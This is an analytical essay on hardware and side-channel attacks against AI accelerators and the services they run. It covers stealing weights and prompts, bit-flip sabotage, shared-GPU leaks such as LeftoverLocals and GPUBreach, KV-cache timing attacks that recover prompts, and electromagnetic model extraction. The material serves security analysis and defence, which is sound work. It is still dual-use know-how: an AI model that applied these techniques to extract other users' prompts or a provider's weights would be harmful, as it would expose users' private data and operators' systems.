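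Some customers' prompts and outputs are much more valuable to an attacker than most. Fortune (2026) reports that companies including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase received access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work, and that about 40 other organisations could use it to scan their own systems and open-source code. The model's answers to these organisations may describe unfixed flaws.

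Even a short head start on such a flaw is useful to an attacker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

An attacker may also find this text outside the accelerator. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default to monitor safety, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A stored copy may be easier to steal than one that passes through a chip in seconds.

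### Correct outputs

An attacker may prefer to make a model give wrong answers, which takes very few changes if they are well chosen. Lee and colleagues describe a method that picks the most damaging bits in a network's weights and needs to flip only 10 to 20 of them to reduce the network's performance to random guessing. In the 70-gigabyte model, 20 bits would be one in 28 billion, but this is only a comparison, since Lee and colleagues worked with far smaller networks than today's language models.

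Random flips mostly do little harm, however, so the attacker must choose which bits to flip, and that requires knowing the weights. An attacker would therefore have to steal a closed model before sabotaging it this way, while anyone can download an open model and study it in advance.

A rival or a hostile government might want to ruin a service outright. Inference never rewrites the weights, so the damage would affect every user of that copy until the operator reloaded them, but the operator would soon notice. A narrower change could be worth more. Lee and colleagues also mention attacks that make a network misclassify only certain inputs. Someone who altered a bank's fraud detector to accept one type of payment might go unnoticed for longer, and would keep the money after the bank repaired the model.

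### Computing capacity

An attacker who wants chip time does not need to read any secrets, but must control many chips for many hours. Epoch AI assumed rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour for an H100 in its Grok 4 estimate. At those prices, a week of time on 1,000 hijacked H100s is worth $320,000 to $370,000. Those likely to want this time include cryptocurrency miners, buyers cut off by export controls, and criminals who want to run models without supervision.

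Computing time loses its value faster than any other asset here, since nobody can store it for later. Stealing large amounts of it quietly is also hard, because an operator with busy machines would notice the missing capacity. But even a small share can be valuable. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and a thousandth of that is nearly $10 million.

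Attackers who can only shut machines down could demand a ransom or work for someone who profits from the outage. A hardware attack looks like an expensive way to cause an outage, since a stolen cloud password may be enough.

### A foothold on the host

The last asset is a way into the server, either through the accelerator's driver, which often has extensive privileges, or through the host memory that the IOMMU lets the accelerator reach. An attacker who took control of the host this way would also gain access to whatever the host can reach, such as prompts before they arrive at the chip, login details for other machines, and cryptographic keys.

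If the operator stores the weights encrypted, an attacker who has a copy of the encrypted file needs only the key to obtain the entire model. Stealing that 256-bit key from the host can then achieve as much as reading 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits from the accelerator.

An attacker may need to change just as little. Computers keep tables that record which program may use which part of memory, and one wrong entry can give a program access to another program's data. Nearly every type of attacker would want this access, but it matters most when several customers share a host, because a customer who already controls a whole physical server gains little by breaking into it.

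### Do stolen weights lose their value too quickly?

A strong objection to the second premise is that weights soon become outdated. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of model capabilities, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Anyone willing to wait four months could download a comparable model legally and for free.

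In a more recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found a similar result. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was 177 days behind.

Suppose that stolen weights are worth $100 million on the day of a model's release and that their value falls evenly to zero over four months. An attack costs $2 million and has a 5% chance of success:

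| Time of theft | V | pV − C |
|---|---|---|
| Release day | $100 million | +$3 million |
| After two months | $50 million | +$0.5 million |
| After three months | $25 million | −$0.75 million |

Slow leakage makes stolen data less valuable because the data ages while the attacker copies it. To copy 70 gigabytes in 120 days, an attacker would need about 54,000 correct bits per second without a break, and the copy would be out of date on the day it was complete. Finishing in a week would take about 930,000 bits per second.

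The objection applies well to a company that wants a stolen model for ordinary business. It is weaker if the thief gets the model before release, because laboratories may, as Raschka notes, have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Competition from open models does not reduce the value of stolen prompts. A diagnosis or a trade secret in a prompt can stay sensitive for years, whatever happens to the model that processed it, and a pasted password is useful until its owner changes it. A foothold on a host can also outlast a model, because the operator may load the next one onto the same machine. Sabotage and stolen computing time benefit an attacker immediately or not at all, so competition from open models hardly affects their value.

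The weights may also keep their value longer if the attacker wants a particular ability. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, compared with six to ten months in its earlier tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the same model significantly less capable in this field than the strongest closed American models. These estimates are well under a year, but six months is a long time for an attacker who can use the model to break into computers.

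For such an attacker, the market price is a poor measure of V. Anthropic charges at least $8 per million input tokens for Mythos 5.2, and five times as much for output, but sells access only to organisations it has vetted. It restricts access because people could use the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. A criminal group cannot buy those skills at the listed price, so the weights are worth whatever it could do with them before a similar model becomes freely available. The harm from an attack with a biological weapon would continue after an open model caught up.

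The restricted skills may also be present on chips that serve a more widely available model. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which the company offers more broadly with safeguards that block or limit risky uses. The chips that serve Fable 5.2 therefore presumably hold much the same weights. A thief could run those weights without any safeguard that works outside the model, but would still need enough accelerators for a model of that size, so governments and well-funded groups are more likely thieves than individuals.

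## What counts as a hardware attack and where the attacker must be

The third premise is that attackers can get into a position to observe or disturb the chips. Millions of people can send a question to a cloud model, but very few have physical access to the hardware it runs on. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the access each kind of attack requires.

### The definition and what it leaves out

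A hardware attack relies on how a chip physically behaves or shares its parts, and not only on a software error. In *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, Rahaman, Paria and colleagues similarly contrast software-only threats with attacks that exploit physical effects and the internal workings of the processor.

An attack through a driver bug is not a hardware attack. If the bug lets a program write to memory it should not reach, the chip has still worked as designed, and fixing the driver ends the attack. The same is true of bugs in containers, the packages that keep programs apart on a shared operating system.

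Model extraction, which copies a model by querying it, is not a hardware attack either. The model's answers would be essentially the same on any chip that did the arithmetic correctly, so replacing every GPU with a TPU would not stop the attack.

The distinction matters for repairs because, as Lee and colleagues explain, hardware weaknesses often come from inherent or intended features of a design, such as power use that varies with the data, so nobody can simply remove them. It also matters for the argument. If every break-in at an AI data centre counted as a hardware attack, the third premise would be easy to satisfy, but satisfying it would not show that the chips were vulnerable.

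### Five positions

Researchers usually classify hardware attacks in other ways. Lee and colleagues sort them by what is attacked: the memory and connections outside the accelerator, the accelerator chip itself, or the design before manufacture. Mohammadi and colleagues sort them by whether the attacker only observes or also interferes, and by whether the attack requires physical contact or only software.

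Knowing which part is under attack does not settle who could attack it. To read the wires between an accelerator and separate memory chips, an attacker needs a probe. To flip bits in the same memory, an ordinary program may be enough. The technique is called Rowhammer, and it repeatedly activates rows of memory cells until bits in a neighbouring row change. For a cloud service, it is more useful to sort attackers by where they are:

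1. An ordinary user of an API (application programming interface, the means by which programs call a model over a network) chooses what to send and when, and sees the answers and how long they take.
2. A co-tenant on the same chip runs programs on the accelerator that also does the victim's work.
3. A co-tenant on the same host uses another accelerator, or only the CPU, in the victim's server.
4. Someone with physical access can attach instruments, remove parts or cut the power. This group includes the operator and its technicians as well as intruders.
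5. Someone in the supply chain can alter a chip before the operator receives it, for example by adding a hardware trojan, a malicious circuit.

An attacker needs a few dollars and an email address to get the first position. A rental is enough for the second and third if the cloud puts different customers on the same chip or host.

A co-tenant on the same host can sometimes learn about a chip without running anything on it. Mohammadi and colleagues describe *Spy in the GPU-box*, an attack in which a program on one GPU used competition for cache memory to infer information about work on another GPU. A hardware attack on the host's processor is a more direct route because, as Lee and colleagues note, it can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

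Physical access allows the widest range of attacks. Lee and colleagues list lasers and electromagnetic pulses that flip bits, disturbances to the clock or power supply that cause wrong results, and fine probes that read values inside a chip. An attacker can also strip a chip layer by layer to recover its design, although this destroys the chip.

The operator has the best physical access but often has little need for it, because it already controls the host's software. It would have a reason to use a probe if confidential computing kept that software from reading the data. A burglar, or a technician who can enter the machine room but has no password for the servers, doesn't control the software and so has more reason to attack the hardware.

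An attacker in the supply chain has to alter the chip long before any customer uses it, usually without knowing who that customer will be. The attacker could reach many services at once, but would still need a way to trigger the alteration or to get data out of a guarded data center.

### How customers share an accelerator

A co-tenant can attack from the same chip only if the operator lets customers share it. According to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, a typical request for a GPU under Kubernetes (software that distributes containers over many machines) gives exclusive access to the device.

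Time-slicing makes several programs take turns on one GPU. For example, an administrator can present one GPU as four, and the GPU then divides its time equally among all the processes running on it. NVIDIA says that time-slicing does not isolate memory or faults. AWS says much the same in *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS*, but Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* lists address space isolation among the benefits of time-sharing.

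The companies probably mean different things by isolation. Each process on an NVIDIA GPU has its own page tables, which translate the program's addresses into locations in physical memory, so an ordinary program has no address for another program's data. But time-slicing does not reserve a fixed part of the memory for each program, and the programs take turns using the same caches and arithmetic units.

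NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on a GPU at the same time, so that one can use capacity another leaves idle. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* gives a limit of 60 program contexts per GPU under the default settings. The programs have separate address spaces, but their kernels may run on the same block of arithmetic units. A fatal fault in one program also crashes all the others on that GPU.

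MPS is a poor choice for customers who do not trust each other. By default, it serves only one user at a time. An administrator can lift this restriction, but NVIDIA warns that doing so is suitable only where isolation between users does not matter. An older edition of NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* recommended MPS only for cooperating processes that effectively form one application.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), NVIDIA's most isolated form of GPU sharing, divides a GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own share of the arithmetic units and its own route to memory. NVIDIA says that no two partitions share cache banks, memory controllers or the lines that carry memory addresses. A program that floods its own part of the memory system should therefore not slow programs in other partitions, which would remove the delays that many spying programs measure. But all the partitions are on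 one chip and presumably share a power supply.

Operators can also combine these methods, for example by time-slicing a MIG partition, so an attacker who learns that a cloud uses MIG still doesn't know how many programs share a partition.

### What the clouds sell

Researchers disagree about how common shared GPUs are. Mohammadi and colleagues say that AWS and Microsoft's Azure typically share GPUs among users who may not trust each other. Trail of Bits, in *LeftoverLocals* (2024), considered it unlikely that either service offered shared GPU machines, but found too little public information to be certain.

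AWS's own announcements support Trail of Bits. AWS introduced G6f, its first machines with partitioned GPUs, in July 2025 (*Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs*, 2025). The smallest has an eighth of an NVIDIA L4 GPU and 3 gigabytes of its memory. Unless AWS keeps the rest of the chip for the same customer, different customers can now share an L4.

AWS promotes G6f mainly for graphics, but *Amazon EC2 G6 Instances* also recommends fractional GPUs for running trained models that don't need a whole L4. The entire chip has 24 gigabytes of memory, which can be divided into eight slices of 3 gigabytes. The 70-gigabyte model used as an example earlier would not fit on the chip, and the smallest slice holds fewer than 3 billion one-byte weights. An attacker on a G6f machine might find a company's speech recogniser or document classifier on the same chip,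 but not a frontier language model.

Google's Kubernetes service, GKE, supports time-sharing, MPS and MIG. Google describes MIG as hardware isolation for up to seven containers per GPU. AWS's equivalent service, EKS, supports time-slicing. On both services, a customer divides its own GPUs among its own containers. Unrelated parties share a GPU only if the customer resells the capacity, as a small AI company might when it runs its clients' programs on rented GPUs. This may happen even if the cloud provider keeps its own customers fully isolated from each other.

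All these arrangements are meant for work too small to fill a GPU. A large model fills many chips and leaves its provider no spare capacity to rent to other customers, so the most valuable weights are likely to be on chips without co-tenants.

Where customers do share chips, the attacker still has to be placed on the same chip as the victim. Suppose a cloud divides each of its 10,000 GPUs into eight slices and assigns customers to slices at random. An attacker who rents one slice on each of 100 GPUs has a little under a 1% chance of sharing a chip with a particular victim, but may share chips with up to 700 other customers. Chip sharing is therefore more useful to a criminal who will take any valuable data than to a spy with a specific target, unless the spy can influence where the cloud places customers.

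### What an API user can reach

An API user does not run code on the accelerator, because only the provider's kernels process the prompt. The user can affect the values these kernels process and the amount of work they do, but cannot load another program, choose memory addresses or read a power sensor.

An attacker who can only send prompts, which is the most accessible position, cannot carry out most published hardware attacks. Reading leftover data requires a kernel that copies it, Rowhammer requires precisely timed reads of chosen memory rows, and a contention channel requires a program that uses the same hardware and measures its own delays.

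The boundary is less clear for other forms of cloud AI. A customer who deploys a model on a managed endpoint may also be able to upload code that runs with it. Some chat services let the model write and run programs for the user, but these programs would normally run on a CPU server separate from the accelerators. The user would have to break out of that server's software protections before attacking an accelerator.

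### Timing a shared KV cache

An API user can still measure how long a response takes, which makes one serious attack possible. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. A provider can save computation by keeping the KV cache for that text and reusing it when a later request begins the same way, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner.

If the provider reuses the cache across customers, an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send the guess and time the response. A fast answer suggests someone has recently sent the same text. The attacker then adds possible next tokens to the guess and repeats the test, recovering the prompt piece by piece.

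*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) collects results from earlier attacks of this kind. One, *EarlyBird*, succeeded 89% of the time and needed about 113 requests per token. Another, *PromptPeek*, recovered whole prompts with 95% success and needed 148 to 306 requests per token.

At *EarlyBird*'s rate, recovering a 20-token secret would take about 2,250 requests. Chu and colleagues give a cache lifetime of five minutes for Anthropic, so the attacker would have to send about eight requests per second. Recovering a 1,000-token prompt in that time would take about 376 requests per second, which a provider should notice unless the attacker spreads them over many accounts. DeepSeek's caches last hours or days, which would give an attacker much more time.

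Providers can keep a separate prompt cache for each customer, which stops one customer from detecting another's text, so caching alone does not show that prompts are exposed. However, separate caches slow responses. In tests by Chu and colleagues, they delayed the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a Llama model with 13 billion weights and by 8.3% to 38.9% for one with 70 billion. The researchers propose sharing only the parts that contain no private information, which recovers some of the lost speed but depends on software to identify what is private.

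Chu and colleagues call this a software-level channel, and it falls outside the definition of a hardware attack because the delay reveals whether the serving software skipped some work, not how the chip behaves or whether two programs competed for it. It would work on a GPU, a TPU or a CPU, and a change to the caching rules would stop it on all of them. The attack shows that an ordinary user can steal prompts from a carelessly designed service, but it isn't evidence that the chips are vulnerable.

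### LeftoverLocals

LeftoverLocals, which Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024, is closer to the boundary of what counts as a hardware attack. Each compute unit in a GPU has a small, fast local memory for data that a kernel uses repeatedly. On affected GPUs, the victim's data stays in this memory after the victim's kernel finishes. If the attacker's kernel runs next, it can copy that data. The attacker needs fewer than ten lines of code and no special privileges.

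Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop graphics card with about 5.5 megabytes of local memory. The victim was chatting with a language model of 7 billion weights, and each query leaked about 181 megabytes in total. The attack had two steps:

1. The attacker copied about 2.5 megabytes of weights from each layer, or roughly 80 megabytes over the model's 33 layers. This is too little to rebuild the model but enough to recognise it among public models and download the rest.
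2. The attacker then watched for the final layer. Its weights took up about 128 megabytes, but its input was only about 4 kilobytes and fitted into local memory as a whole. By combining the stolen input with the downloaded weights, the attacker could calculate the word that the victim was about to see.

Some words were missing, repeated or wrong, but the attacker could follow the conversation. For the demonstration, Trail of Bits replaced one of the victim program's routines with a more conventional version that leaked the necessary data more simply. The second step also relies on the model being public. With a closed model, the attacker would have to get the weights of the final layer some other way.

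Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the leak on chips from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. It found no leak on NVIDIA or Intel GPUs, and NVIDIA confirmed that its products were unaffected. Most cloud GPUs were therefore not exposed to this attack. But AMD's data-centre chips were exposed, and the company's list of fixes includes several Instinct models.

According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the company began releasing fixes in May 2024, starting with the Instinct MI300X. The Instinct MI210 received its fix for leaks between virtual machines in June 2025. Windows computers with the card from the demonstration also received a fix that month, almost 17 months after the disclosure. AMD lists fixes for leaks between virtual machines, which suggests that renting customers separate machines on one GPU had not been enough to keep their data apart.

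An updated machine may still be unprotected, because an administrator has to turn on AMD's fix. The fix is a new operating mode that stops processes from running in parallel and clears data between them. It is off by default because it slows down a GPU that several processes would otherwise share. A simpler fix in an open-source driver used a separate kernel to clear the local memory, but it was unreliable because the attacker's kernel could run first.

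LeftoverLocals counts as a hardware attack because it depends on two programs using the same physical memory in turn. It is a borderline case because, like an ordinary bug, it can be fixed in system software, by clearing the memory before the next program uses it. The attacker has to share a chip with the victim. Trail of Bits saw the leak on Linux servers with several users, including between containers, but did not demonstrate it on a commercial cloud.

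### GPUBreach

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines a physical fault with a software flaw. It uses Rowhammer to change a GPU's page tables, then exploits weaknesses in NVIDIA's driver to take control of the host. This still counts as a hardware attack because, even if a corrected driver protected the host, the bit flips alone would let the attacker read and change other programs' data in GPU memory.

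The attacker must be able to run ordinary CUDA programs on the GPU. Taking control of the host does not require a second tenant on the chip, so giving each customer a whole GPU does not by itself prevent the attack. An attacker who rents a container would gain control of an operating system that other customers may also be using. An attacker who rents a whole virtual machine usually controls its operating system already, and would still need to escape the virtual machine.

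Lin and colleagues used an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory, and switched off its error-correcting code (ECC). They found two cloud providers, both unnamed in the paper, that rented out A6000 and A4000 GPUs with ECC off by default. They did not focus on MIG because operators mainly use it on server GPUs with HBM, and the team knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on those. GPUBreach therefore shows what a tenant can do on one class of GPU that some clouds rent out, but not on the chips that serve the largest models.

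### Attacks by position

An ordinary API user can carry out only one attack in the table, and it is the only one that is not a hardware attack. The same-chip attacks involve graphics cards, workstation GPUs, other shared GPUs and rented FPGAs.

| Attack | Position needed | Hardware on which researchers showed it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing a shared KV cache (a software channel) | API user | Language-model services; does not depend on the chip | Chu and colleagues |
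| Reading leftover local memory (LeftoverLocals) | Same chip | AMD desktop GPU for the conversation; leak also on Apple and Qualcomm GPUs | Trail of Bits |
| Timing the switches between programs (*Leaky DNN*) | Same chip | Time-sliced GPUs | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| Rowhammer followed by a driver exploit (GPUBreach) | Same chip for other programs' data; any CUDA program for the host | NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6, ECC off | Lin and colleagues |
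| Sensing power with a circuit on the chip | Same chip | Cloud FPGAs | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| Cache contention between GPUs (*Spy in the GPU-box*) | Same host | System with several GPUs | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| Reading power use through software (*DeepTheft*) | Same host | CPUs | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| Recovering weights from electromagnetic emission (*BarraCUDA*) | Physical access | NVIDIA GPUs for embedded devices | Mohammadi and colleagues |
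| Reading memory after a power cut | Physical access | DRAM; on-chip memory of general-purpose processors | Lee and colleagues |
| Hardware trojan | Supply chain | Research designs | Lee and colleagues |

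## Reading a model or its inputs from power use and electromagnetic emission

The fourth premise is that an attacker in the right position can learn or change enough on a chip to matter. One way to learn something is through a physical side channel, which leaks information through the chip's power use or electromagnetic emission. The attacker only takes measurements, and the chip keeps working normally. Most experiments needed an instrument next to the chip, but some used a sensor circuit on the chip itself.

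### Why power use depends on data

A chip represents every number as a row of bits. When a bit switches between 0 and 1, it charges or discharges a tiny capacitance, which draws current. Some numbers cause more switching than others. For example, multiplying by 127 (01111111 in binary) tends to use more power than multiplying by 128 (10000000), because 127 has seven 1s and 128 has only one.

The number of 1s in a binary value, called the Hamming weight, is a rough guide to power use, which also depends on what the same circuit held a moment earlier. Changing currents also produce changing magnetic fields, so a small antenna close to the chip can pick up similar information without touching a wire.

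### Matching measurements with predictions

A trace is a record of power use or emission over time. A single trace can sometimes show features such as the boundaries between a network's layers. Individual weights are much harder to see, so attackers look for them with statistics.

Suppose a chip multiplies known inputs by one secret weight, and an attacker wants to know whether the weight is 3, 5 or 9. For each guess, the attacker works out how many 1s each product would have and compares the predictions with the measured power. The measurements here are invented:

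| Input | 1s in product if weight is 3 | If 5 | If 9 | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11.8 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12.3 |
| Correlation with measured power | −0.09 | 0.99 | 0.53 | |

The predictions for 5 rise and fall with the measurements, so 5 is the best guess. Real traces are far noisier, and an attacker needs many more of them.

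This method requires known inputs and a known architecture. An attacker who has an identical chip can instead run known computations on it, record the resulting traces, and compare them with the victim's. In *SoK*, a review of physical attacks on neural networks, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) assume that every attacker has a second, identical device, is physically close to the victim's device, and faces no countermeasures.

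### TPUXtract

The best-known attack on a Google chip, *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), uses the second approach to recover the layer settings of neural networks running on an Edge TPU. The Edge TPU is much smaller than the TPUs in Google's data centres, and Google puts it in phones and small developer boards. It performs 4 trillion operations per second on about 2 watts, while NVIDIA's Rubin GPU performs more than 4,000 times as many 8-bit operations per second.

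The settings include each layer's type, its number of nodes or filters, the size of the filters, and the activation function, a simple operation on the layer's results. Kurian and colleagues counted 5,528 possible combinations for a single layer. A layer's emission also depends on the layers before it, because they determine the size of its input. An attacker who wanted a reference recording of every two-layer network would need about 31 million recordings, and for 28 layers the number has 105 digits. Earlier attacks had therefore covered only limited sets of networks, and failed when the victim's network was not among them.

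TPUXtract avoids this by making its reference recordings, or templates, during the attack:

1. The team recorded the emission of the unknown network with a probe above the chip.
2. They ran every candidate for the first layer on the same equipment and recorded each one.
3. They correlated these templates with the unknown trace. The best match gave the first layer's settings and showed where it lay in the trace.
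4. They fixed the first layer at these settings, made new templates for the second, and continued until the trace ended.

The number of templates now grows only in proportion to the number of layers, so the smallest network tested, with 28 layers, needs about 155,000. The attack took about three hours per layer. At that rate, it takes three and a half days for the smallest network and about a month for the largest, which has 242 layers.

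The team tried the attack on 18 image-processing networks. The attack got every setting right in 14 of them, and its average accuracy was 99.91%. The errors in the other four were small. In one, for example, it found 963 nodes in a layer that had 965.

This result is impressive, but the attacker had a lot of freedom. The team removed the chip's fan and heat sink to bring the probe closer, and could load its own models onto the device. It also assumed that the attacker would correctly guess how the layers were connected. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers, and the trace does not show which two. The team found a way to identify them when the outputs are added, but it involves setting some of the victim's weights to zero, and the paper leaves open how an attacker would do that. The method didn't work for layers that join the outputs end to end.

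### Did TPUXtract copy the models?

NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, describes the result in much stronger terms than the paper does. In it, Kurian says the researchers "have effectively made a copy of the AI model", and the release gives the recreated model's accuracy as 99.91%.

The attack did not recover any weights, which the paper lists among its limitations. The 99.91% figure measures how closely the recovered settings match the true ones, not how often a copy would give the same answers as the original. The researchers had no such copy to test. A thief with the settings would still have to train a model or get the weights some other way. Aysu, another of the researchers, refers in the release to recreating "a very close surrogate", which may be possible for someone with suitable training data.

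Attempts to read weights from other chips have had partial success. Lee and colleagues describe one on a commercial edge accelerator as not entirely successful even on very basic networks. Kurian and colleagues list an earlier attack on an AMD-Xilinx accelerator that recovered the weights of a network's first two layers. Recovering weights from deeper layers is difficult because the attacker must know each layer's inputs, which depend on the weights of all the layers before it. Horváth and colleagues found in simulations that errors spread from layer to layer in this way and make current methods inefficient.

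### Recovering images on the Edge TPU

Inputs can be easier to recover than weights because the first layer processes them directly, they are small, and an attacker may want only a rough picture. Lee and colleagues explain that power use changes noticeably where neighbouring pixels differ a lot, so a power trace can reveal an object's outline. The attacks in their review worked mainly on handwritten digits and on medical images with a plain background.

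In *Leaking at the Edge* (2026), Pankner, Gnad and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology measured the Edge TPU's electromagnetic emission and used a generative neural network to turn the traces into pictures. They could reconstruct images that networks of several different architectures had processed. A generative network may fill in plausible details that the trace does not contain, so a convincing picture can make the leak look larger than it was. But even a partly correct picture of a face or a medical scan could be harmful.

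TPUXtract and the Karlsruhe attack together show that someone who holds the device can learn the structure of the network and something about its inputs. This is a serious problem for a camera or a portable scanner. Pankner and colleagues contrast such devices with data centres, where they consider attacks that depend on easy physical access infeasible.

### Colour pictures from a sensor on the chip

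An attacker who shares an FPGA with the victim does not need physical access, because they can load a sensor onto the same chip as the victim's circuit. The sensor is built from ordinary logic. It sends a signal down a chain of simple circuit elements and measures how far the signal gets in a fixed time. When the victim's circuit draws more current, the voltage on the shared supply drops and the signal moves more slowly, so the distance it travels indicates power use. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, an October 2026 study by researchers at Yale and Northwestern, describes a sensor of this kind that takes up less than 7% of the FPGA.

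Earlier attacks with such sensors had recovered small grey pictures, 28 pixels wide. The new study produced colour pictures, 224 pixels wide, from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The researchers reached colour in two ways:

- If the victim's circuit processes red, green and blue one after another, the attacker gets a separate trace for each and can put the colours together. These pictures were clearly the better ones.
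- If the circuit processes all three at once, which the researchers consider more common in fast designs, the trace yields only shades of grey. A neural network then guesses the colours, and the results looked pale or unnatural.

Both reconstructions rest on the generous assumption that power use follows the brightness of each pixel. The physics supports a weaker assumption, that it follows the pixel's Hamming weight, which has only nine possible values for an 8-bit pixel. The researchers therefore also tested whether a neural network could recognise pictures from Hamming weights alone. They converted 50,000 ImageNet pictures in software, and their networks chose the correct class out of 1,000 for 59% to 74% of them, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. This large test involved no sensor, so it shows how much an attacker could learn from a perfect measurement.

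With the real sensor, the researchers tested only nine pictures for the Hamming-weight attack and five for the reconstructions, because each picture took about 33 minutes to record. They attribute this to a slow connection to the computer and expect better equipment to cut the time to less than a second. Other conditions also favoured the attack. The target was only a single filter of a network's first layer. The researchers slowed the filter to 25 megahertz, amplified its signal, and ran nothing else on the chip. They also had it process each picture more than once so that they could record one half at a time.

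They call the work a proof of concept, and add that Amazon still gives each of its cloud FPGAs to one customer at a time, so the attack isn't directly possible there. The experiment shows that distance alone doesn't protect a victim who shares a power supply with an attacker. But a tenant on a GPU or TPU can't build such a sensor, and would have to rely on power readings that the cloud exposes to software, like those *DeepTheft* used.

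### Why accelerators are harder to read than cryptographic chips

Engineers have studied physical side channels for decades on chips that hold cryptographic keys, such as those in bank cards. Lee and colleagues give three main reasons why neural accelerators are harder targets than these chips, but the reasons may not all apply to a data-centre chip that serves many requests at once.

An accelerator generally runs the same steps in the same order whatever the data. For example, it can compute an activation function with a circuit that always takes the same number of cycles, whereas on some microcontrollers the time depends on the input value. This reduces leakage through timing but not through power. A fixed schedule may even help an attacker who measures emission, since it makes traces easier to line up and compare, and TPUXtract depends on layers having recognisable patterns.

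In a data centre the schedule is less regular. Requests of different lengths join and leave the batch, so the work keeps changing. Some large language models also use only part of their weights for each token, and which part depends on the token, so the chip's activity again depends on the data. This variation blurs the traces, but some of it reveals information about what users are doing. This first reason therefore gives a data-centre chip little protection against someone with a probe.

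**Many units work in parallel.** The attacker measures the chip's total power use or emission. If n multipliers run at once on unrelated numbers and contribute equally to the total, even a perfect prediction of one multiplier's contribution has a correlation of only 1/√n with the total. For the 65,536 multipliers in Google's first TPU, that is 1/256. The number of traces an attacker needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so it would be about 65,536 times as high as for a multiplier running alone. Current chips have even more multipliers.

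Batching makes this harder still. To test guesses about a weight, an attacker has to know the numbers the chip multiplies by it, and in a shared batch he knows only those from his own requests. An attacker who wants another user's prompt has to separate it from the other prompts in the batch. The attacks on the Edge TPU did not face this problem because that chip can process only one input at a time.

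However, the weights stay the same for as long as the service runs, and the chip uses them constantly. The Rubin GPU in the earlier example needs 3.6 milliseconds to read all 70 gigabytes of weights, so it could do so about 24 million times a day. An attacker with lasting access to the machine could therefore collect plenty of traces. The attacker could also send many requests at quiet hours to know more of what each batch contained. Parallel work also does little to hide the architecture, because the size of a layer affects how long the whole chip spends on it.

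A model contains far more secret data than a key, but an attacker can test guesses for one weight at a time, as in the table above. Attacks on keys also guess one piece at a time. With 256 possible values each, 70 billion one-byte weights require about 18 trillion comparisons, which is a large but feasible amount of computation. It is harder to get a clean enough measurement of every weight across dozens of layers, as errors build up from one layer to the next.

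The size of the weights also does nothing to protect the architecture or the users' inputs, which are far smaller.

For a large model in a data centre, parallel processing and the amount of data make the theft of complete weights through emissions very unlikely with the methods published so far. The many other requests being processed protect a prompt more than its own size does. Text may also be harder to recover than an image, because an image with slightly wrong pixels is still recognisable, while a slightly wrong token number can give an unrelated word.

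### Has anyone attacked a data-centre TPU or Trainium this way?

There seems to be no published physical side-channel attack on either chip, though the best available lists are from 2024 and a later attack could have been missed. Horváth and colleagues classify 27 studies, of which 13 attacked FPGAs, 8 CPUs and 6 GPUs. None attacked a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. The comparison in TPUXtract adds two accelerator designs for edge devices, Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2 and NVIDIA's NVDLA, but no custom data-centre accelerator. It also includes an attack on NVIDIA's K40, a 2013 GPU for servers and workstations, which recovered the arrangement of a network's layers. Lee and colleagues mention attacks on larger commercial accelerators, which also recovered architectures.

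Kurian, Dubey and colleagues write in *No TPU Left Behind* (2025, revised 2026), a paper on defences, that nobody has yet demonstrated a side-channel attack on a language model running on an edge device, where access is far easier than in a data centre.

The absence of an attack is weak evidence that these chips are safe, because few researchers are able to try one. To make templates, an attacker needs a chip of the same kind to open and measure. Anyone can buy an Edge TPU, but Google only began selling its data-centre TPUs to outsiders in 2026, and Amazon rents out Trainium but doesn't sell it. Large chips are also harder to measure. The TPUXtract team could remove the heat sink from a 2-watt chip and cool it with a separate fan, but an accelerator that uses hundreds of watts needs its cooler in place, where a probe would go. An attacker might measure the power supply instead, but the signal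 would be coarser.

Cloud providers could open and measure their own machines, and Horváth and colleagues count them among the plausible attackers. But a provider that controls the host's software has little need to measure the hardware with a probe.

### A defence for Edge TPUs and its cost

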